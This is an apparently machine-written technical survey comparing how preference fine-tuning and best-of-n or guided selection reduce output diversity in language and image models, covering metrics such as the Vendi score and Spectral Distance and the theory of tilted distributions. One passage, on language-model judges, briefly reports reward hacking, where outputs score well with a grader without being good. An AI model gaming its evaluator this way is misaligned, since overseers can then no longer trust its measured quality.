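# Diversity loss in text and image generators: preference fine-tuning compared with selection

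## Preference fine-tuning, selection and guided sampling

Language models and image generators work partly by chance, so the same prompt entered twice usually yields two different texts or pictures. Developers fit both kinds of generator to human preferences in two broad ways. Preference fine-tuning trains the generator further, changing its weights (the numbers that determine how it responds to a prompt) so that outputs people prefer become more likely. Selection and guided sampling leave the weights unchanged. Selection picks among finished outputs, while guided sampling steers an output as it is being generated. All these methods favour some kinds of output over others, so they can all make a generator's outputs more alike. Diversity loss is a fall in the variety of outputs relative to a stated earlier model. Mode collapse is the severe case, in which nearly all outputs are of one or a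 few kinds.

Someone who asks for sixteen stories or pictures wants them to differ, because sixteen near-copies are little more useful than one. Whoever builds the system needs to know whether preference fine-tuning or selection reduces variety more, and how much computation each requires.

### How a model produces a text or an image

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, uses them to draw one token at random, and adds that token to the text. The probability of a whole continuation is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. An early draw, such as a character's name, constrains all the later ones.

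Several settings change these draws without any training. Temperature sampling divides the scores by a number $t$ before converting them to probabilities, and a $t$ below 1 shifts probability towards tokens that were already likely. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least a chosen threshold, so the number of candidates varies with the context.

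A diffusion model works on the whole picture at once. During training, a fixed procedure adds noise to real images step by step, and a neural network learns to reverse it. To make a new image, the sampler starts with pure random noise, $x_T$, and applies the network many times, passing through $x_{T-1}, x_{T-2}$ and so on to a clean image, $x_0$. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) describes each step in most popular samplers as a random draw from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The network predicts the centre of that distribution from the current noisy image, the step number and the prompt. Stable Diffusion, an open model used in much of this research, adds and removes noise in a compressed representation of the image, and a decoder turns the final result into pixels.

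Flow-matching models, the newer design, train on mixtures of an image $x_0$ and noise $x_1$ along a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, and learn the velocity $x_1 - x_0$. They generate an image by following that velocity backwards from noise, in 40 steps by default for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The path obeys an ordinary differential equation (ODE), which has no random term, so the same prompt and starting noise always give the same image. Converting the ODE into a stochastic differential equation (SDE) adds fresh noise at every step. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) explains that an ODE sampler takes all its randomness from the starting noise, while an SDE sampler also takes it from the steps, and that in principle both produce the same distribution of images. Researchers can hold the starting noise, or seed, fixed and compare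 the images it gives before and after training.

### Training a language model on preferences

The standard recipe has three stages, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. First comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Hired labellers wrote good answers to prompts, about 13,000 prompts in the training set, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Next, labellers ranked between four and nine model outputs for the same prompt, and from these rankings the team trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. The usual assumption behind such training is the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the chance that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ to the difference between their scores:

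$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

The third stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) proper, though the name often covers the whole recipe. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the weights to raise the score. Unchecked, this would reward any trick that the reward model happens to overrate. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, here the SFT model:

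$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the new model's answers, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the new model concentrates on answers that the old one rarely produced. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) say that the penalty keeps the model producing the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and that it maintains variety by preventing collapse onto single high-reward answers. How well it maintains variety is an empirical question.

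Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which the same paper introduced, reaches for the same objective by a shorter route. The best possible solution to the penalised objective has a known form (the tilted distribution, the reference model reweighted towards high reward), and one can turn that formula round to express the reward through the model itself. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward equals $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. That term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt, which leaves a loss that needs no separate reward model:

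$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The change is largest when the model currently ranks the rejected answer higher. Training can use a fixed set of human comparisons, without new answers from the model.

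### Training an image generator on preferences

Unlike a language model's probability for a text, a diffusion model's probability for a finished image is intractable to compute exactly, because many different paths through the noise could end at the same picture. Black and colleagues avoided this problem with denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), which treats each denoising step as a decision, since the probability of a single step is easy to compute. DDPO gives the reward only when the image is finished, then makes the steps that led to high-reward images more probable. The reward only has to be a number, so it can be an aesthetic score trained on human ratings or simply the size of the compressed file.

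DDPO limits how far each update may move from the weights that produced the current batch of images, but its objective contains no penalty for drifting from the original model. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, added such a penalty to a similar method. They could not compute the KL divergence between finished images, for the reason just given, so they penalised the sum of the divergences at the individual steps, which is an upper bound on it. KL figures for image generators are therefore often upper bounds, and may not be directly comparable with those for language models.

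*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to flow matching. Reinforcement learning has to try different actions, which a deterministic sampler doesn't allow, so the method uses the SDE form during training. For each prompt, the model generates a group of images, and each image is judged relative to its group by taking its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. To save compute, the model generates images in only 10 steps during training and returns to 40 afterward. The objective again includes a KL penalty.

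If the reward model is itself a neural network that reads images, the generator can be trained more directly by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each of the generator's weights would change the final score, so that the weights can be adjusted accordingly. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) applied this method under the name DRaFT, sending the gradient back through the decoder and up to 50 sampling steps. A variant that needs less computation backpropagates through only the last $K$ steps, as the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) explains. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the DRaFT objective as expected reward alone, with an optional KL penalty. They describe a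 related method, ReFL, as taking its gradients at randomly chosen sampling steps. They describe Diffusion-DPO as a version of DPO for images that learns from a fixed set of human comparisons, measured against a reference model, without using a reward model.

Even with the same reward, these methods can differ in whether they penalise departures from the original generator. DPOK, Flow-GRPO and Diffusion-DPO build in such a penalty. DDPO and plain DRaFT do not, so their results are little evidence of how a penalised method would have behaved.

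### Selection and guidance

Fine-tuning takes a lot of compute once but adds none afterwards, since the fine-tuned model produces each output in a single run. Selection and guided sampling leave the weights unchanged, so they avoid this training but need extra compute for every output.

Best-of-n draws $n$ outputs from the reference model, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. It changes only which output the user sees. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) set $n$ to 16 in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, so they generate and score sixteen summaries for each one they return. A user who wants sixteen different stories, each the best of sixteen, has to generate 256. For images, generating sixteen candidates at 50 denoising steps each takes 800 steps for one picture. Best-of-n can only return an output that the reference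 model can produce within $n$ tries.

Particle methods select among images during generation. The sampler generates several images in parallel, periodically estimates the final reward of each unfinished image, then copies the promising ones and drops the rest. The model's weights don't change. A run with eight particles takes about eight times as much denoising computation as a single image, plus the computation for the reward estimates. Copies need fresh noise after the split, because a deterministic sampler would turn them into identical images.

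Guidance changes the denoising steps themselves. The common form, classifier-free guidance, runs the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, and combines the two noise predictions. Fan and colleagues write the combination as

$$\bar\epsilon = w\,\epsilon(x_t, t, z) + (1-w)\,\epsilon(x_t, t),$$

where $z$ is the prompt and $w$ the guidance scale. At $w = 1$ the second term vanishes. Above 1, the step overshoots in the direction in which the prompt pulls the image. The price is roughly double the network computation per image, whatever the scale.

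A reward can also steer sampling. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studies noise optimisation, which repeatedly generates an image and calculates how to change the noise to raise the image's reward score. Its experiments use 50 rounds of 100 sampling steps, or 5,000 steps per image. With that much computation, the method can find high-reward images that best-of-n would probably miss, but it can also produce images further from what the reference model would normally generate.

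### Two kinds of variety

Per-prompt diversity is the variety among several outputs for the same prompt, and across-prompt diversity is the variety among single outputs for different prompts. Kirk and colleagues measure both by sampling 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts. For per-prompt diversity, they score the variety of each set of 16 and average over the prompts. For across-prompt diversity, they take one output from each prompt and score the variety of the resulting 500. Both calculations can use any diversity metric.

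Ouyang and colleagues give an example prompt for a short story in which a bear visits the beach, befriends a seal and goes home. Sixteen answers to it have high per-prompt diversity if the bears go for different reasons and the friendships start in different ways. Across-prompt diversity compares answers to different prompts, such as one story each about the bear, a wise frog and another character. It is low if all the stories open with the weather and end with a lesson about friendship.

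For images, Jena and colleagues use the prompt "An astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, cinematic, dramatic" with six different seeds. Per-prompt diversity here is how much pose and background vary across the seeds, for example whether the unicorn always faces the same way under the same sky. To judge across-prompt diversity, one would compare single images from different prompts, such as an astronaut, a street scene and a bowl of fruit, and check whether they share a palette and kind of lighting.

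A model that gives every prompt its own fixed answer has no per-prompt diversity but may have plenty across prompts. The reverse is harder to produce, since outputs that vary widely for each prompt will generally also vary in a sample of one output per prompt. Someone who wants sixteen stories from one request cares about per-prompt diversity, while a teacher reading essays that a whole class wrote with the same chatbot, each from a different prompt, will notice diversity across prompts.

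### Compared with which model?

A language model goes through several training stages and may lose variety at each, so any claim that a method reduced variety needs to name the model used for comparison. Kirk and colleagues compare RLHF with the SFT model it started from, which isolates the effect of the reinforcement-learning stage but leaves out any earlier effect of supervised fine-tuning. Their best-of-n samples also come from an SFT model, with a reward model choosing the winner. Because both methods use a reward model, a gap between them points to the way of optimising rather than the use of a reward model.

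Baseline models are also shaped by their earlier training. For instruction following, Kirk and colleagues used an SFT model that another project, AlpacaFarm, had trained on answers written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. If those answers were already uniform, the baseline is too, and comparing other models with it cannot reveal that uniformity. When no SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues train a reference model on the preferred answers alone, so it already favours those answers before DPO begins.

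In image work, the reference is usually the original pretrained generator, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, so the baseline is simpler to identify. But the baseline also includes the sampling settings. The DRaFT experiments used a guidance scale of 7.5, so comparing those images with images from a base model sampled at a scale of 1 would measure the combined effect of guidance and training. Differences in temperature cause the same problem for text.

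## How diversity is measured in text and in images

A diversity metric turns a set of outputs into one number, and its designer has to decide what makes two outputs different. Two stories can share a plot but few phrases, and two pictures can have the same pose and background but differ in almost every pixel. Many metrics score each pair of outputs and average the scores, so the result depends heavily on how they compare two outputs.

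### Text: wording and meaning

The simplest text metrics count n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. Distinct-n divides the number of different n-grams in a set of texts by the total number of n-grams. It falls as texts get longer, because words recur. A generator that picked words uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 10,000 would use about 952 different words in a text of 1,000 words, a ratio of 0.95. In a text of 10,000 words it would use about 6,320, a ratio of 0.63, although nothing about the generator had changed. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) correct for length by dividing by the number of different n-grams that random draws would give:

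$$\mathrm{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]},$$

where $N$ is the number of different n-grams found, $C$ the total number of n-grams and $V$ the number that could occur. The random generator scores about 1 at both lengths. Real text repeats common words much more than a uniform draw would, so the correction is only approximate.

EAD measures only wording, so it counts a paraphrase as new material. Sentence-embedding distance better reflects differences in meaning. An encoder network such as Sentence-BERT turns each text into a vector, called its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have nearby vectors. The distance between two texts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and the diversity of the set is the average distance over all pairs.

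A third approach uses natural-language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one statement implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the basic version, a trained NLI model labels every pair of outputs. A contradiction adds 1 to the diversity score, an implication subtracts 1, and a neutral pair adds nothing. This works well for short answers to a question, where "the bear went home" contradicts "the bear stayed at the beach", but less well for stories, because two stories with nothing in common rarely contradict each other. Kirk and colleagues used all three kinds of metric in their study of RLHF.

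### Images: pairs and reference sets

Pairwise metrics for images also compare representations from a trained network. LPIPS compares an image-recognition network's internal responses to the two images at matching positions, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. Moving the unicorn from left to right therefore changes LPIPS a lot. DreamSim combines features from several large image models, tuned on people's judgements of which of two images looks more like a third. It reflects layout, pose and content more than fine texture. CLIP distance is one minus the cosine between two image embeddings from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, so it depends mostly on what the pictures depict. In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) average LPIPS and DreamSim distances over pairs to detect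 what they call diversity collapse. They check separately for semantic collapse, in which images stop showing what the prompt asked for, since a model could produce varied pictures of the wrong thing.

Recall and coverage compare a set of generated images with a reference set, usually of real images. To compute recall, one turns every image into a feature vector and draws a sphere around each generated image, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest generated neighbour. Recall is the share of reference images that fall inside at least one sphere. Coverage draws the spheres around the reference images instead, and is the share of those spheres that contain at least one generated image. A few stray generated images can raise recall because their spheres are very large, but they have less effect on coverage.

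Jena and colleagues compute recall with $k = 10$, using images from the base model instead of real images as the reference set. The base model therefore has perfect recall by construction, and a fine-tuned model cannot exceed it even if its outputs are more varied. A fall in this kind of recall shows only that the fine-tuned model no longer covers some of the base model's images.

### The Vendi score

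Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a metric that works for any kind of output, provided someone supplies a similarity function. It borrows from ecology, where the effective number of species in a population is the exponential of the entropy of its species distribution. Given $n$ outputs, one builds a matrix $K$ of pairwise similarities, with 1 for an output compared with itself. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$ are non-negative and sum to 1, so one can treat them as the shares of $n$ independent kinds. The score is

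$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right).$$

It runs from 1, when all outputs are identical, to $n$, when no two have anything in common.

Two sets of outputs can have the same mean pairwise distance but different Vendi scores. Suppose a model returns four outputs that form two pairs of duplicates, and the two pairs are completely unlike each other. Of the six possible comparisons, two have distance 0 and four have distance 1, so the mean is 0.667. If the model instead returns four different outputs and every pair has similarity 1/3, each distance is 2/3 and the mean is again 0.667. The Vendi score uses the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix divided by the number of outputs. For the duplicates, these are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, and the score is 2. For the four different outputs, they are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, and the score is $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.46.

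Friedman and Dieng's toy similarity rule gives an intermediate case. Two shapes have similarity 1 if they share both form and colour, 0.5 if they share only one, and 0 if they share neither. A set containing a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square has eigenvalues 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0.

| Four outputs | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical pairs, unlike each other | 0.667 | 2.00 |
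| Every combination of two forms and two colours | 0.667 | 2.83 |
| Every pair with similarity 1/3 | 0.667 | 3.46 |

Someone who asked for four stories and received only two, each repeated once, would notice the difference between the first row and the last, but the mean does not reflect it.

Mean distance also flattens out as variety grows. In a large sample divided evenly among wholly distinct kinds, it is about 0.5 for two kinds, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight, whereas the Vendi score doubles each time. Friedman and Dieng note that effective numbers can be compared using ratios and percentages. However, the maximum Vendi score depends on $n$, so a score from 16 outputs is not comparable with one from 50. Some studies use a version called order 2, which gives more weight to the most common kinds and would be 3 instead of 3.46 for the last row of the table.

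### When the style is supposed to change

A developer who fine-tunes an image generator may want its pictures to look different, perhaps cleaner or more painterly. Metrics that compare images with a reference distribution give the model a worse score for this change. Jena and colleagues call this problem "reference mismatch", a term from earlier work on preference fine-tuning, where a penalty for moving away from the reference model also held back features that people preferred.

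The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) shows how it affects measurement. FID summarises each set of images by the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of its features in Inception, an image-recognition network, and computes

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

The first term grows whenever the average image moves, whatever happens to variety. Jena and colleagues' Spectral Distance leaves out the means and compares only the eigenvalues of the two covariance matrices, which give the variance along each main direction in which the images differ:

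$$\mathrm{SCD} = \sum_i \left(\lambda_1^{(i)} - \lambda_2^{(i)}\right)^2.$$

A second version takes logarithms of the eigenvalues first, so that it compares relative rather than absolute spread.

Suppose a base model's images vary along two features, with variances 4 and 1. One fine-tuned model keeps the same average image but shrinks the variances to 1 and 0.25. Another moves the average by three units and swaps the variances. FID is 1.25 for the first model and 11 for the second, which makes the narrower model look much better. Spectral Distance is about 9.6 for the first and 0 for the second.

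Spectral Distance cannot distinguish a gain in spread from a loss because it squares the differences, so one has to check the eigenvalues to tell which occurred. It also does not measure whether the new images are any good, and a model that had learned to draw a different and unwanted range of subjects could score a perfect 0. Finally, variance does not measure how many kinds of image a generator produces. A generator that alternates between two very different pictures can have as much spread as one that produces many moderately different ones.

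### Variety among acceptable outputs

Random strings of letters would score well on most of these metrics. Friedman and Dieng say that the Vendi score should be used alongside a quality metric. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines diversity and quality in one measure, effective semantic diversity, which counts variety only among outputs that are good enough.

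Their main test uses computer programs, because running a program can check both its quality and its meaning. The team turned competitive-programming problems into 108 open-ended tasks, each describing a function's inputs but not what it should compute. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program is valid if it runs without error and returns something on every test input. Two programs count as the same if their outputs agree on every test input, even if their wording and variable names differ. The score is the number of distinct valid behaviours divided by 32.

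Shypula and colleagues compared base Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, with versions after SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning (RL), using three prompt templates. They counted a model that had been through DPO and then RL as RL, so its results reflect both stages. They also ran a parallel test on 100 creative-writing prompts, using GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial language model, to rate the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs. They scored each pair by multiplying the two quality ratings by the pair's dissimilarity.

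The table gives the change from SFT to RL as Cohen's $d$, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation. Values above 0.8 conventionally count as large.

| Measure | Code | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | +3.19 | +5.79 |
| Quality-filtered diversity | +2.49 | +2.76 |
| Wording (EAD with 4-grams) | −1.20 | +3.60 |
| Program structure | −2.43 | not applicable |
| Embedding distance (code) or judged dissimilarity (writing) | −2.29 | −4.67 |

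On code, the RL models look less varied in wording, structure and embedding distance but produce more distinct working programs, because many more of their programs run. Among valid programs alone, Shypula and colleagues found more duplicates from the RL models than from the SFT models, with an effect size of −3.12 for distinct behaviour. As a hypothetical example, suppose an SFT model and an RL model each write 32 programs. The SFT model's set has 16 that run, with 12 distinct behaviours, and the RL model's has 28 that run, with 16 distinct behaviours. The share of working programs that are distinct falls from 75% to 57%, but the number of distinct working programs rises from 12 to 16.

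DPO had a weaker effect. Its gain over SFT in quality-filtered diversity was 0.39 on code, which was not statistically significant, and 0.96 on creative writing, which was. Base models scored lowest on both kinds of task, mainly because so few of their outputs passed the quality filter.

The creative-writing result is less certain than the table suggests. Shypula and colleagues also report raw scores for their natural-language experiments. For one pair of 8-billion-parameter models, judged quality rises from 58.6 with SFT to 90.7 with RL, while judged dissimilarity drops from 60.2 to 24.8. Because quality enters the product twice, its rise almost exactly offsets the drop in dissimilarity, and the combined score moves from 19.8 to 19.0. Averaged over the comparable models and prompts, the combined score is about 19.4 for SFT and 18.7 for RL, which is hard to reconcile with a large reported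 gain. In a smaller experiment with ten other creative-writing prompts, the difference between SFT and RL was not significant. The increase in varied wording is also tiny, from about 98.7 to 98.9 on a scale that ends near 100. Cohen's $d$ is large only because the models' scores are so close together.

Shypula and colleagues warn that scores from a language model judge are harder to interpret than results from program execution and may be open to reward hacking, in which outputs score well without being good. Preference fine-tuning pushes models towards the kind of text that graders like, so a judge may overrate the quality factor in the product for those models.

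The code result shows that unfiltered diversity can fall while useful variety rises. This applies most clearly when the reference model often fails outright. If nearly all of its outputs are already acceptable, fine-tuning can improve quality only a little, so any new duplication reduces useful variety with little to offset it.

### Testing the metrics themselves

To validate a text metric, researchers need sets of texts whose diversity they already know. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, describe two ways Tevet and Berant (2021) obtained them. They varied the sampling temperature, assuming that higher temperatures give more varied text, and they asked crowd workers to write sets with higher or lower diversity. Shypula and colleagues report that embedding metrics did worse than human judges on the human-written sets. This is a reason to be cautious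 about small differences in embedding distance, particularly when the claim is about ideas rather than phrasing.

Su and colleagues note that human ratings are costly, practical only for small sets and easily influenced by the quality of the writing. Their benchmark avoids raters by controlling the diversity of the text directly. They assembled sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and changed one property at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, or how far apart the topics were. They then checked whether 21 embedding-based measures ranked the sets correctly, and repeated the test with simulated vectors instead of text.

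Mean pairwise distance, the most widely used of these measures, did well on the simulated vectors, but its average rank correlation with the true order fell by about half on real sentences. On the real sentences, the Vendi score averaged 0.77, and the best measure, which computes an entropy over a graph of the embeddings, reached 0.88. No measure was reliable on all three properties. About 18% of a checked sample of sentences had little to do with their labeled topic, but the labels were similarly noisy across the sets being compared.

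These results favour the Vendi score over mean distance, as does the four-output example. But Su and colleagues tested very large sets of single sentences, and the sets relevant here usually hold 16 or 32 outputs of a paragraph or more, so the results don't establish how either metric behaves on them. Su and colleagues also leave open whether people would notice the differences the metrics measure.

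For images, the human evidence behind LPIPS and DreamSim concerns similarity between individual images. As the four-output example shows, a metric can score pairs correctly while its average misrepresents the diversity of the whole set. Jena and colleagues asked people about diversity directly, in a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes. Participants judged the images from one sampling method more diverse than those from unregularised DRaFT, which agrees with recall and Spectral Distance. But the difference was stark, so this agreement is weak evidence that the metrics would track people's judgements when two generators differ only slightly.

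### Length, temperature and the choice of encoder

Preference fine-tuning often changes the length of answers, which affects embedding-based measures of diversity as well as n-gram counts. An encoder may process only the beginning of a long text, and a single vector for a whole essay may reflect mostly its topic. Cropping similarly affects measurements of images and web pages. In *One Tool, One Taste* (2026), the order-2 Vendi score of the same 73 websites was 12.0 for full-page images and 16.3, or 36% higher, for the shallowest crop. The 95% confidence interval for the full-page score was 9.1 to 15.0, so even with 73 items a modest difference in Vendi score could be noise.

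The number of outputs also affects measured diversity. If a model can express only a limited number of meanings, the share of outputs with distinct meanings shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Shypula and colleagues had this problem when they analysed only valid programs, because better models produced more of them and so appeared less diverse. For that analysis they used the average over pairs instead, which approaches a constant as the sample grows.

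Temperature is harder to control for. Shypula and colleagues found that several embedding-based and judge-based scores kept rising with temperature, or ranked the base model as most diverse, even though many of its programs did not run. Quality-filtered diversity fell at both extremes, because programs were repetitive at low temperatures and often broken at high ones. Setting two models to the same temperature doesn't fully solve the problem, because fine-tuning may already have sharpened one model's probabilities. It is fairer to vary the temperature for both models and compare their diversity at the same quality. The same applies to the guidance scale in image generators.

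The encoder determines what counts as variety. When Su and colleagues replaced a semantic encoder with one trained to recognise writing style, the measures could no longer detect differences in topic. Encoders meant for the same purpose also gave different results. Mean pairwise distance was poor at detecting both the number of topics and their balance with one encoder, reasonable at both with a second, and strong on balance but weak on number with a third. A finding that holds under two or three encoders is therefore more trustworthy than one that relies on a single encoder.

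### Comparing text with images

LPIPS distances between images cannot be compared directly with embedding distances between sentences, because the two scales have different zero points and respond to different things. For example, an LPIPS distance of 0.6 and a sentence-embedding distance of 0.3 do not mean that the images are twice as varied as the texts. Using the Vendi score for both does not solve the problem, because its scale depends on the similarity function. For 16 outputs that people would call unrelated, the Vendi score is about 7.1 if a text encoder gives every pair a similarity of 0.5, but about 15.2 if an image encoder gives every pair 0.1.

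One can compare the change from each reference model across modalities. Each comparison with a reference model requires the same metric, prompts and number of outputs before and after, with sampling settings held fixed or varied in the same way for both. The results can be used to test whether preference fine-tuning lowers variety in both text and images, and whether selection lowers it less than fine-tuning does in each. The direction of a change and the ranking of methods within one modality are the most comparable results. Percentages are less comparable, since the same loss of variety can appear as a different proportion under a different encoder. A 30% loss in text and a 20% loss in images is therefore weak evidence that text lost more variety.

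## What theory predicts for training and for selection

Penalised training and best-of-n both reweight the reference model's distribution to make higher-reward outputs more probable. Each has a simple formula for its weights, so one can calculate how much variety it should leave. For training, the formula describes the optimal solution to the objective, which a real training run may not reach.

### The optimum of penalised training

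Fix one prompt, and let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that a model produces output $y$. In the penalised objective, one can move the reward inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator on the right does not sum to 1 over all outputs, but dividing it by its sum $Z$ produces a probability distribution:

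$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every model. The second is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$, the tilted distribution, is the only optimum. *GIST* (2026), a method for choosing training data, uses the same identity, in which a model that misses the optimum falls below the maximum objective value by $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) point out in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* that tilted distributions also achieve the highest expected reward at a fixed KL divergence from the reference model.

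The sum $Z$ cancels when one compares two outputs:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

Halving $\beta$ squares the exponential factor. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the factor grows without limit and all the probability ends up on the output with the highest reward, provided that there is only one and the reference model can produce it. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, they share all the probability in the same proportions as under the reference model. Ties are rare when a reward model gives finely graded scores, but common when a program marks answers right or wrong.

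In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) consider training without a penalty. Expected reward is then highest when the model always gives the highest-reward output, and if several outputs tie, any split among them is equally good. Better exploration would not prevent this collapse to a single output, and neither would a reward that matched human preferences exactly. DDPO and plain DRaFT also have unpenalised objectives, although a run that stops early will not reach this optimum.

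The derivation applies to both text and images. Images vary almost continuously, so as $\beta$ falls, the probability concentrates in a smaller region around the best image. *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) gives exact formulas for a mixture of Gaussian clusters in an autoencoder's compressed space, with a reward that falls with the squared distance from a target point. If each cluster starts with variance 1 and the reward has weight 1, the optimal variance is 0.5 at $\beta = 2$, about 0.09 at $\beta = 0.2$ and about 0.01 at $\beta = 0.02$. As the variance shrinks, the centres of all the clusters move towards the target.

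### Best-of-n reweights by rank

Suppose that no two outputs have the same reward, and let $F(r)$ be the probability that a random output from the reference model scores below $r$. Best-of-n returns $y$ when one of the $n$ draws produces it and the other $n-1$ all score lower. Any of the $n$ draws could be the winner, so

$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = n\,F(r(y))^{n-1}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y).$$

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, place the best-of-n distribution and the tilted one in the same family. Both multiply the reference probability by a non-decreasing function of the reward. For best-of-n, that function depends only on the reward's rank. At $n = 16$, an output at the median reward has its probability multiplied by about 0.0005, one at the 90th percentile by 3.3, and one at the top by 16. Doubling every reward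 would not change these numbers, but it would have the same effect on the tilted distribution as halving $\beta$.

The KL divergence follows from the same formula. Write $u = F(r(y))$ for an output's rank, from 0 to 1. Under best-of-n, $u$ has density $n u^{n-1}$, and the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

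This is 1.84 nats at $n = 16$, 3.62 at $n = 100$ and 5.91 at $n = 1{,}000$. Each further nat takes nearly three times as many samples, so selection needs a very large number of samples to reach a large divergence.

Researchers had often treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound when the outputs are discrete. With a finite set of outputs, the probability of returning $y$ is

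$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = P(\text{reward} \le r(y))^n - P(\text{reward} < r(y))^n,$$

where the probabilities refer to one draw from the reference model. Their simplest case has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large $n$ becomes, the divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, because the most that selection can do is return the better output every time. The formula gives 1.84 at $n = 16$ and keeps growing. Beirami and colleagues also showed that the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely output. If no complete text has a probability above one in a million, the error at $n = 16$ is below 0.0005 nats, so the formula works well for long texts. It can be far off for one-word answers, or when one counts broad kinds of output instead of exact texts.

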